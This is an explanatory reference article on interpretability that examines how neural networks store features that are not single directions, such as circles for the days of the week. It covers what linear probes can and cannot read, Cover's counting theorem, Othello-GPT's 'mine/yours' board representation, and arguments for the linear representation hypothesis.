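# Curved and non-linear features in neural networks, and what linear probes miss

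## What features, probes and steering are, and three ways a feature can be non-linear

A non-linear feature is a property of the input that a neural network stores in some form other than a single direction. The term is used in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what the numbers inside a trained network represent. Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions that add together. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

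Many concepts fit the hypothesis well, including sentiment and grammatical gender, but some don't. In several language models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle. How strongly such a case counts against the hypothesis depends on what "non-linear" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token and each layer, it has an activation x, a vector of d numbers, where d is in the hundreds or thousands. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

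A feature is a property of the input that the activations carry. Take the question "Is the meeting on Monday?" That it mentions Monday is one feature, that it is a question is another, that it is in English a third. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that made the hypothesis popular, tried out three definitions of "feature" and did not commit firmly to any of them. They were more definite about the format. Each feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ and a strength fᵢ, and the activation is the sum

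x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

So the activation for the question about Monday is roughly a Monday vector plus a question vector plus an English vector, and so on. The network can use any amount of non-linear computation to work out from the text whether a feature is present; only the last step, from feature strengths to activation, is linear. Elhage and colleagues expected this format because a network consists mostly of linear maps with simple non-linearities in between. If Monday has a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step, whereas a more complicated code would take several steps to read.

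A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to each other, but a large model seems to represent far more than d features. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the model uses directions that are *almost* at right angles, and the number of these grows exponentially with d. Because these directions overlap slightly, a readout for Monday also picks up a little of every other active feature. This interference is tolerable if few features are active at once. In one of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, five rarely active features had to share two dimensions, and training arranged them as a pentagon.

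### Reading a feature and changing it

The standard way to look for a feature is a linear probe. To build one for Monday, a researcher collects activations from many sentences, leaves the model frozen, and fits a vector w and a number b so that

w·x + b

comes out high when the sentence mentions Monday and low when it doesn't. The dot product w·x measures how far the activation extends along w, so the probe is a bet that Monday has a direction. Seven probes side by side, with the highest score winning, make a classifier for the day. A non-linear probe puts a small neural network or a kernel method in place of the formula, and can draw curved boundaries.

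A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues attribute a good deal of confusion in the literature to treating these as the same thing. To test whether the model uses the information, one has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

Steering does this by addition. The researcher picks a steering vector v, for instance the average activation for Tuesday minus the average for Monday, and replaces x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. If the model's answer for the day after the meeting changes to Wednesday, the direction matters to the answer. Activation patching does it by substitution. The researcher runs the model on a Monday sentence and a Thursday sentence, then replaces all or part of the Monday activation with the Thursday one. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen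 and colleagues (2026) patched with averages, subtracting the mean activation for the old value and adding the mean for the new one. This is mathematically the same as steering with α fixed at 1, so the shift is always from one observed average to another, whereas a free α can push the activation to places it never reaches without intervention.

All of these need someone to name the feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns a dictionary D of many more than d directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In the form that Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give, it computes strengths z = ReLU(xW), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training minimises

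‖x − zD‖² + λR(z).

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and R(z) penalises using many dictionary entries at once. If a model used a separate direction for each day of the week, we would hope to find seven entries, each active for a different day. The hypothesis is built into the method because every dictionary entry is a single direction.

### Three meanings of "non-linear"

What counts as a counterexample depends on the version of the hypothesis. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form, in which some features are directions, from a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions. Smith argued against the strong form combined with the assumption that a person could understand what each direction means, and wrote in a later review that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong".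 No single curved feature can disprove the weak form. Lee and colleagues object that nothing can disprove it, because a defender can always reply that a non-linear feature is not one of the "some". They would prefer each claim to specify its model, layer, feature and dataset.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, pointed out a different ambiguity in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The original definition combined the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly. Linear behaviour means that features' vectors add when the features occur together, and that a feature's vector grows longer as the feature grows more intense. Olah considers this second claim much more fundamental. He thinks most interpretability work would need only small changes if some features had several dimensions, but that researchers would have to start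 over if features didn't add and scale.

In the mildest sense of "non-linear", a feature fills a flat subspace of two or more dimensions. Locating an activation in a plane takes two numbers, w₁·x and w₂·x, and each is an ordinary linear readout. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) note in a footnote to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the features they found are linear in that each lies in a small linear subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. The label is meaningful only if the feature also can't be split into simpler parts, as latitude and longitude can in their example. A feature that can't be split contradicts the one-dimensional claim, and the strong form too if "direction" means a single direction, but it is consistent with the claims about adding and scaling. Engels and colleagues therefore kept the sum and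 replaced each vector wᵢ with a matrix Vᵢ whose columns span the feature's own subspace, with the different subspaces nearly at right angles.

A second sense concerns where the values lie inside the subspace. Put the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and each later day 360/7 degrees further on. A day at angle θ then has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), and a linear probe on the plane can return only

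a cos θ + c sin θ + b,

a wave that rises once and falls once in the course of the week. The angle itself climbs steadily from Monday to Sunday and then drops back to zero. No choice of a, b and c turns the wave into the angle, so the position along the curve (the intrinsic coordinate) is not a linear function of the activation, even though both coordinates of the plane are. Arithmetic with fixed vectors goes wrong for the same reason. The vector that carries Monday exactly to Tuesday, added to Thursday, ends up well outside the circle and slightly back towards Wednesday.

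Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, distinguish features that lie along a ray from features that lie on a circle by how activations move. When a feature on a ray gets stronger, the activation moves parallel to the feature's vector, whereas a point moving around a circle centred on the origin moves at right angles to its own vector. Projecting an activation onto the directions in which it could locally move should therefore keep the rays and remove the circles. They tried this on a small network trained both to add modulo 53, which such networks do with circles, and to copy a sparse list of eight numbers. Keeping only the projected part left copying almost intact but reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the remainder preserved addition and badly damaged copying. The network's 16 dimensions gave it room to keep the two tasks separate,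 and its circles were nearly perfect, which is when the test works most cleanly.

A curve contradicts the claim that features are one-dimensional. It also contradicts any version of the linear representation hypothesis in which a linear map reads out a concept's value, if that value is the position along the curve. It need not contradict Olah's version, because each point on the circle can lie on its own ray from the origin, with the angle giving the day and the distance giving the intensity. "Is it Tuesday?" then still has a corresponding direction. Sums that allow such curved terms have several names. Bhalla and colleagues use "additive mixture of manifolds", and Mackey and colleagues use "weak linear representation hypothesis", though they mean something different by "weak" than Smith does.

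In the most radical sense, the code is non-linear, so no linear projection isolates the feature. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and stores everything in one state vector. The task was to repeat up to nine random symbols. In the larger networks, with 512 and 1,024 dimensions, each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace, and patching that subspace changed the output as predicted 91% and 100% of the time. In the smallest, with 48 and 64 dimensions, the same patching never worked, yet these networks repeated 95% and 97% of sequences perfectly.

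The networks used the same directions for every position, but at different scales. If the symbols were days, Monday would be a long vector in one position and a short vector pointing the same way in another. Similarly, the number 35 holds a 3 and a 5, but no linear function of a two-digit number returns its second digit. One has to identify the larger part, subtract it and look at what is left, which is why Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations. To test this account, they edited the state by adding the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled for the position. The output changed correctly 83% and 87% of the time.

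This result is a counterexample to the strong form. It also fits poorly with Olah's version, in which a vector's length should represent intensity, because here the length represents position. But the result comes from tiny networks trained on an artificial task, and the larger networks, which had enough space, developed linear subspaces. This is largely consistent with what Elhage and colleagues had suspected, that non-linear codes are possible but usually inefficient.

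A network can also write a feature linearly in a way that no linear probe can read accurately. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the smallest example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose a single number goes up by 1 when a text mentions Monday and down by 1 when it mentions rain, and each happens independently in 1% of texts. The best linear readout explains half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A readout that sets negative values to zero explains about 99% of the variance of "Monday", because it fails only when both features appear together. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, therefore divide the hypothesis into linear representation, which this example satisfies, and linear accessibility, which it violates. They prove that if at most k features are active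 at once, the number of neurons needed grows roughly with k² for linear readouts, but only with k if any decoder is allowed.

### The dimension of a curve and of the space around it

A curve's dimension can mean either of two numbers. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the curve, which is always one. The surrounding dimension, or embedding dimension, is the number of dimensions the curve bends in, which is two for a circle, three for a helix, and more for a curve that twists in further directions.

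A linear probe can predict a feature accurately even when the feature is curved. Gurnee and colleagues studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters since the last line break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a single curve, but capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. A linear probe on the same model still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. From that score alone, a researcher might have wrongly concluded that the counts lie along a straight line.

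Common estimators of dimension measure different things. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) contrasts linear estimates with non-linear ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual linear method, finds the directions along which the data vary most and counts how many are needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. On a clean circle it gives two. Non-linear methods use the distances between neighbouring points and should give one. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, propose that in brain recordings the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the neurons encode, and the embedding dimension reflects how the neurons process them. Intensity can add an intrinsic dimension, because a circle that can also shrink towards zero sweeps out a disc, which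 has two. Gurnee and colleagues leave intensity out when they call their curve one-dimensional.

Papers in this area usually call such a curve or surface a manifold. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat when one zooms in far enough on any point. Bhalla and colleagues describe their use of the term as "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and take the strict definition as a working assumption. Their caution makes sense for the days of the week, where the data form only seven clusters of points and a circle drawn through them is a guess about what lies between.

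## What a linear probe can and cannot read from a circle or a curve

The days of the week let us calculate exactly what a linear probe can recover from a circle. Engels and colleagues found the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon, so the evenly spaced circle described above is a fair model if we ignore noise. Numbering the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday puts day k at angle 2πk/7. The numbers below are this reference's own calculations unless a source is named.

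### Asking for the number of the day

The obvious thing to try is a linear regression from the activation to k. Its best possible prediction for day k is

3 − sin(2π(k + ½)/7) / sin(π/7),

a single wave over the week, centred on the average day number, 3.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Best linear prediction | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.80 | 5.25 | 4.00 |

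Rounding these predictions gives the right day only for Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. Monday comes out as 2, which is Wednesday's number, and Sunday as 4, which is Friday's. For n evenly spaced values, the regression has

R² = 6 / ((n² − 1) sin²(π/n)),

which is 0.66 for seven days, 0.63 for twelve months, and 6/π², or about 0.61, for a continuous angle such as the time of day. A researcher might take 0.66 to mean that the model represents the day only roughly, when in fact the activation determines it exactly.

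As with the angle, the largest errors come from the jump between Sunday and Monday, which a wave with one peak a week can't reproduce. Starting the week on Sunday only moves them to Saturday and Sunday. Curvature on its own causes much less error. If a quantity runs evenly along half a circle, a linear probe predicts it with an R² of 0.99, and along three quarters of a circle the R² is still 0.90. This is probably part of why a linear probe did so well on the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which lie along a curve that doesn't close up.

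The cure is to ask for something else. Engels and colleagues used a circular probe, which is a linear map P fitted to minimise the sum over prompts of

‖Px − (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))‖².

To avoid overfitting, they first project the activation x onto the five directions of greatest variance. On the idealised circle, this probe reaches an R² of 1 for both outputs. An arctangent, which has no trainable parameters, then converts the two outputs into an angle. The probe that scored 0.66 was also linear, so its lower score came from the target it was trained to predict.

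Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives the general rule. Write the curve that a concept traces as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z),

where z is the concept's value, the u's are fixed directions and the f's are functions of z. For the circle, d is 2 and the functions are cosine and sine. Now apply a probe w·x + b to many activations that share the same z. If the rest of what they contain is independent of z, its contribution averages out to a constant, and what remains is w·φ(z), a weighted sum of the f's. Those weighted sums are therefore the only targets that a linear probe can hit exactly, and for a circle the day number isn't one of them. An ordinary regression probe fixes its target in advance, whereas Modell's Manifold Probe learns which targets are readable.

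### Asking yes/no questions about the day

There are 2⁷ = 128 possible yes/no questions about the day of the week, since each assigns "yes" or "no" to seven points. A linear probe on the plane outputs "yes" on one side of a straight line. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so the "yes" days must form one unbroken run. There are 42 runs of one to six days, and including "every day" and "no day" brings the number of questions a probe can get fully right to 44. These include "Is it the weekend?" and "Is it Tuesday?", but for "Is it Monday, Wednesday or Friday?" the best line gets only five of the seven days right.

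A linear probe can answer more questions if the model also writes cos 2θ and sin 2θ, the second harmonic, into two further dimensions. The days still lie along one closed curve, but the curve now bends through four dimensions. The probe's output can rise and fall twice over the week, so it crosses the threshold up to four times and the "yes" days can form two separate runs. This makes "Monday or Thursday" answerable and raises the total to 114 of the 128 questions. The remaining 14 have three separate runs, as in "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", and become answerable when the model adds the third harmonic. The extra dimensions also improve the regression on the day number.

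| Dimensions the curve spans | R² for the day number | Yes/no questions a straight cut can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 44 of 128 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 114 of 128 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 128 of 128 |

The same totals follow from a general result, Cover's counting theorem. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave a new proof of it but credited several earlier authors, and traced their method back to the geometer Schläfli. The version for cuts that need not pass through the origin appears in Chvátal, Goldsmith and Yang (2013), in *Brains and pseudorandom generators*. A straight cut can produce at most

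2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)]

labellings of m points in n dimensions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Points reach this maximum if they avoid coincidences such as three on a line in the plane, and the seven days do. With m = 7, the formula gives 44, 114 and 128 for n = 2, 4 and 6.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the theorem by adding one point at a time. Suppose the six days from Monday to Saturday are points in the plane that allow 32 labellings, and we add Sunday. Each old labelling gives at least one new labelling, with Sunday on one side of the line or the other. It gives two if the line can pass through Sunday without changing the other days' labels, because a tiny shift then puts Sunday on either side. Forcing the line through Sunday removes one degree of freedom, so the number of old labellings that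 give two new ones is the number of labellings for six points in one dimension, which is 12. The new total is 32 + 12 = 44.

Cover also showed that if a cut has d adjustable weights, a random labelling of 2d points has a 50% chance of being separable. A line in the plane has three weights, counting the threshold, so it can produce exactly half of the 64 labellings of six points. With the twelve months on a flat circle, a straight cut can produce only 3% of the 4,096 labellings. That share rises to 27% in four dimensions and 73% in six.

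These limits still matter in a large model, even though its activations have thousands of dimensions. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the formula allows every labelling of up to 4,097 points. But Cover's theorem assumes that the points spread out in all the available dimensions, and points on a circle don't. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extended the theory to data of this sort. They found that the count is higher for curved sets that spread across more directions, and that the capacity is twice the number of dimensions the data span. (If the data consist of several pieces, the piece that spans the fewest dimensions sets the limit.) A linear probe can therefore separate points on a flat circle only as well as it could in two dimensions, however wide the model is.

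The large number of dimensions does matter for overfitting. Real activations also encode the rest of the sentence, and that information spreads across many dimensions. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred training sentences will therefore probably separate "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" from the other days perfectly on the training set by memorising the sentences, and its failure would show only on new sentences.

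The limit of 44 questions out of 128 is less serious than it sounds, for two reasons. First, most of the 128 questions are about arbitrary groups of days that nobody would ask about, and the natural groups, such as "weekend" or "before Thursday", tend to be runs of consecutive days. Second, a model that needs to answer a question a linear probe can't read from the circle can add one direction for it, without bending the curve enough to answer every question. For example, digits alternate between even and odd, so when the ten digits lie on a flat circle, no straight cut comes close to separating the two groups. If the model adds a direction that alternates between +1 and −1, a linear probe can easily separate them.

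The count shows whether a cut exists, but not how much noise the cut can tolerate. On the flat circle of radius 1, the point for Monday is 0.38 away from the line that joins its two neighbours, and any cut that isolates Monday has to fit in that gap. For a month, the gap is only 0.13. Bending the circle helps here too, because it widens the gap. If the seven days use three harmonics of equal strength, with the vectors still of length 1, the gap grows to 1.17 and all seven points are equally far from one another. Giving each day its own direction and subtracting the average would also make them equally far apart, so the seven points alone can't show whether the model has a very bent circle or seven separate features.

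### A property stored in the distance from the centre

So far the angle has carried all the information. Now suppose that the angle gives the time of day, and the radius is 1 for times today and 2 for times tomorrow. The activations form two concentric circles, and the probe has to tell whether a time is today or tomorrow.

The best straight cut just touches the inner circle. All of today is on one side and a third of tomorrow is on the other, so if the two are equally common, the cut is right two times in three. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a yes/no probe, won't find this cut. Both circles have their average at the centre, so no direction scores higher on average for tomorrow than for today. The logistic loss has a single minimum, which must be at w = 0 because rotating the data changes nothing. The fitted probe therefore gives every input a 50% chance of being tomorrow.

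A linear probe can separate today from tomorrow if it also receives the squared distance x² + y², where x and y are the coordinates in the plane. This input equals 1 for today and 4 for tomorrow, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them without error. Cover pointed out in 1964 that a circle, a sphere or any other quadratic surface becomes a flat cut once the squares and products of the coordinates are added as inputs, and the counting theorem then applies to it. In a real activation, the squared length of the whole vector would mix in every other feature. The probe would instead need (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)², where x is now the activation vector and w₁ and w₂ span the plane that holds the circles. A circular probe for the time of day would find that plane.

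Language models may not store any feature in a circle's radius alone. The circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 vary in radius with what they call "intensity". But intensity usually also has its own direction, at right angles to the circle's plane, which makes the shape more like a cone. A flat cut across a cone separates the narrow end from the wide end, so a linear probe would succeed at reading intensity. In effect, the model has already supplied the extra input the probe needs. Small recurrent networks with "onion" representations are cleaner examples of codes based on magnitude.

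### Wrong target, inseparable question, non-linear code

A linear probe can therefore miss something for three quite different reasons, and each has its own remedy.

When a linear probe fails because its target is wrong, the remedy is to change the target rather than use a stronger probe. A small neural network could predict the day number almost perfectly where linear regression reaches 0.66, and comparing only those two results might lead someone to conclude that the model stores the day non-linearly. A linear classifier with one output per day would prevent that mistake. It gets every day right on the idealised circle, because a straight line can separate any single day from the others. Sine and cosine are the better target if the researcher also wants to know how the days are arranged.

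A question is inseparable when linear probes can read every individual value, but no single linear boundary groups the values as the question requires. We can still answer it by reading the day first and then looking up the answer. The failure of a probe trained directly on the question shows that the model hasn't computed the answer in a form that a later layer could read in one linear step.

Alternatively, a non-linear probe can compute the second harmonic itself, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 and sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ. With squares and products of the coordinates, a probe on a flat circle can answer the same 114 questions as a linear probe on a curve with the second harmonic. The question "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" needs cubic terms. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested the hardest case, in which 2N points around a circle have alternating labels. For every N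 from 2 to 8, polynomial probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance and couldn't fit even the training points, while probes of degree N scored at least 0.985 on new points.

If the *code* is non-linear, as with the two concentric circles, changing the target doesn't help, because no linear readout separates the values. The probe has to be non-linear, but a powerful one may learn to compute the answer instead of reading it from the activations. Lee and Kondor argue for low-degree polynomials. Because a model's coordinates are partly arbitrary, they want a family of probes that stays the same when someone rotates, stretches or shifts the activation space. They prove that the only such families with a limited number of parameters are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, of which linear probes are the simplest useful case. But with 4,096 dimensions, even a degree-2 probe needs about 8.4 million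 coefficients for one yes/no question, so they prefer to build the quadratic part from a few products of linear readouts, such as (v₁·x)(v₂·x).

Researchers tested probes on subject–verb agreement in three small language models from the Pythia family. Agreement depends on whether two values match, singular with singular or plural with plural, and a single linear boundary can't separate matches from mismatches. In an artificial version with two independent values, a linear probe scored 0.501, which is chance, and a quadratic probe scored 1.000. For real sentences, the researchers trained separate linear probes on the subject and the verb, then combined their scores. A linear combination reached 0.73 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a single product raised this to between 0.90 and 0.96. Including every square and product reached only 0.82 to 0.87, apparently because of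 overfitting.

This case is non-linear if one counts agreement as the feature. One could instead count the number of the subject and the number of the verb as the features. Both can be encoded linearly, and agreement is then a relation between them that a linear probe cannot read.

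## The case that features are directions and linear methods are enough

The agreement example suggests that a defender of the linear view would answer most apparent counterexamples by looking for different features that linear probes can read. The strongest form of the view is that this nearly always works, and that any information later layers use has a direction under some natural description. Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders would then be enough, as long as researchers look for the right features.

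### Evidence and reasons for expecting directions

The idea that features are directions goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that older language models assigned to single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Lee and colleagues list many later examples in large models, including sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and political leaning. In Claude 3 Sonnet, turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge pushed the model's text towards the bridge. But one set of word embeddings that solved 75% of the analogies in one test solved under 30% in a larger one. Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations whose two terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and CEO.

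Elhage and colleagues give two reasons to expect features to be directions, besides the ease of reading a direction in one step. A neuron that compares its input with a template fires more strongly when the match is closer, so its output is already a strength along a direction. And once a layer has learned to respond to a direction, it can respond the same way in contexts that were absent from training, so the network needs less training data. Capacity doesn't seem to be an obstacle, since Garg and colleagues prove that a layer can store exponentially many sparse features in a form that the next layer can still read linearly.

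### The argument from the architecture

Some theorists have tried to show that a transformer must represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known earlier proofs apply only to the last layer, just before the model scores possible next tokens. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) offer an argument that extends to earlier layers.

The argument starts from the parts of a transformer that pass information through a linear map. One is the unembedding, which turns the final activation into a score for every token. Another is the OV circuit, the part of attention that copies information from one token to another. The weights of these maps are the same in every context, so if the concept of France has to pass through one of them, the model should encode it in the same way whether the text says "France" or "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

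Formally, let h(c) be the activation in context c, let f(c) be the feature's value there, and let W be the linear map. Saurez and colleagues call a feature communicable if different contexts can share a value and if there is a vector φ such that

φ·W h(c) = g(f(c))

for every context c, where g is some function of the value. Setting w = Wᵀφ turns the left side into w·h(c). Two contexts with the same value must then have the same projection onto w, and can differ only at right angles to it. The theorem concludes that the information about the feature lies in a subspace that depends on the feature and the weights but not on the context.

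The weak point is that the theorem assumes linear decodability. It shows that whatever a linear map reads, it reads in the same way everywhere, but not that a model must store its features so that a linear map can read them. Strictly, the proof also covers only the part of the information that this particular readout uses. The theorem doesn't rule out curves either, because g can be any function. If g is the cosine of the day's angle, the day of the week on a flat circle counts as communicable. According to Saurez and colleagues, the subspace for a feature with K values has at most K − 1 dimensions, which is one for a yes/no feature but six for the days. They acknowledge that they can't say when it shrinks to a single direction.

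Saurez and colleagues' own experiment shows how much their argument depends on its premise. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the final linear map with a small neural network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. They count the circle as the *linear* outcome, so their argument isn't directed against circles.

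The result also limits how far the argument applies to an ordinary transformer, because every layer contains an MLP, a small neural network of the same general kind. Each MLP neuron starts with a dot product, but several neurons together can extract information that no single dot product can. The theorem therefore doesn't cover features that only MLPs use or, as Saurez and colleagues note, features that only affect which tokens the model attends to. The argument is strongest for information that the model copies between tokens or sends straight to its output.

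They also tested a more practical prediction, that the activation for a word gives the direction of its concept. Without any training, they used the activations for class names to classify descriptions that avoid those names. In Llama 3 8B, this correctly classified 83% of descriptions with five countries and 84% with six classes of animal, but only 52% with six emotions. These figures come from whichever attention head did best, so they overstate how well the method works.

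### Othello: a non-linear board that became linear

The best-known case of finding the right feature was at first evidence against the view that linear methods are enough. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps between two of the mover's own. The model received only the names of the squares played, without the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

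Li and colleagues tested whether the model represented the board by training probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than their 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes reached an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe's output matched a board with one disc flipped, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board. The model evidently represented the board and used it to predict moves, but the representation was apparently not linear.

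In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. Their measurements for the black/white labels differ slightly from those of Li and colleagues.

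| Probe | Labels | Lowest error rate at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

Simple arithmetic explains the first row. Let s be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when s × t = 1. A linear probe can't compute this product even if the model stores both s and t as directions, which is the same obstacle as with subject–verb agreement. Averaged over a game, roughly half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 25% of the time, which is the error rate Nanda and colleagues found. In hindsight, it makes sense for the model to represent discs as "mine" and "yours", because the rules are the same for both players and one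 computation can then serve both.

The probe could have been accurate even if the model didn't use the information it detected, so they used the probe to steer the model. To flip a disc, they added the "mine" vector for that square at each layer. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors with no edit, 0.12 with the earlier editing method, which works through the non-linear probe, and 0.10 with simple addition.

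The linear readout also helped them explain how the model works. Because the residual stream is a sum, a linear readout of it splits exactly into one contribution per component. They used this to find that attention heads in the first layer mark which squares have already been played by writing a vector that points nearly opposite to the "empty" direction.

Li and colleagues measured correctly, but they wrongly inferred from a linear probe's failure on one set of labels that the model represented the board non-linearly. Before concluding that a feature is non-linear, researchers therefore have to consider what else the model might be representing, and people are bad at guessing this. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto the model.

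But the freedom to relabel is also a problem for the linear view, because if any relabelling is allowed, no result could disprove it. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It could be a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. Elhage and colleagues concede that even the non-linear codes they constructed could count as linear with "more exotic features". The Othello relabelling is still convincing, because "mine" and "yours" are simple labels that fit the rules of the game, and because adding their vectors changed the moves as predicted.

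### Place, date and the position of objects

Discs have only a few possible states, so Othello says little about quantities that vary continuously. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through the Llama 2 models and fitted linear regressions from the activation at the end of each name to its coordinates or date. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

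| Names | Target | R² | Ranking error | Ranking error for held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | latitude, longitude | 0.91 | 7% | 16% |
| Places in the US | latitude, longitude | 0.86 | 12% | 19% |
| Places in New York City | latitude, longitude | 0.36 | 26% | 43% |
| Historical figures | year of death | 0.84 | 12% | 12% |
| Songs, films and books | release date | 0.89 | 11% | 12% |
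| News headlines | publication date | 0.75 | 18% | 20% |

The ranking error for a name is the share of names whose predictions are closer to its true place or date than its own prediction is, so random predictions would average 50%. Replacing the regression with a small neural network raised R² by at most 0.015, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the representation is linear.

They also raised an objection to their own result. If the model had only a yes/no feature for each country, a probe could still produce a decent map by adding up the country directions, each weighted by that country's latitude. That map would exist only in the probe. To test this, they left whole countries, states, centuries or decades out of the training data (the last column). The errors rose substantially for places and very little for dates, but stayed below chance level in every case. The probe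 tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. They considered this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own.

I find the evidence that a linear probe can read these values much stronger than the evidence that they lie along a straight line. As calculated above, a linear probe reaches an R² of 0.99 on values spread along half a circle, so a substantially curved representation could also give 0.91. Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to limited numbers of principal components. The probes needed far fewer components to put the values in the right order than to predict them accurately. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to converting the model's coordinates into human ones, but a curve would produce the same pattern.

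*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama 3.2 3B represents the positions of objects, using sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes distinguished six spatial relations with an accuracy of 1.00 at all three layers tested. But each sentence states the relation, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a word such as "above".

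A more informative test is whether the relations add up. Tehenan and colleagues added the average activations for "above" and "left" and compared the sum with the average for "diagonally above and left". Such sums were off by only 6° on average after projection onto a few principal components, but by 67° in the full activation space. So the relations add well within a small subspace, but much of the activation doesn't fit this pattern. Steering along these directions worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but that can't easily explain why "behind", a single word, did worst.

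### Olah's reply, and what is left to argue about

Engels and colleagues reported circular features for days and months, and relabelling can't turn a circle into a single direction. Olah gave a different answer in a 2024 note for Anthropic, *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* There he drops the requirement that features be one-dimensional but keeps the requirements that they add and scale.

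Treating intensity as scaling still restricts what a curved feature can look like. The whole curve has to shrink towards a common zero point as the feature weakens, so only a change of angle can change the meaning. A circle centred on that point meets this requirement, but two concentric circles for today and tomorrow would not, because distance from the centre would indicate the day rather than the intensity.

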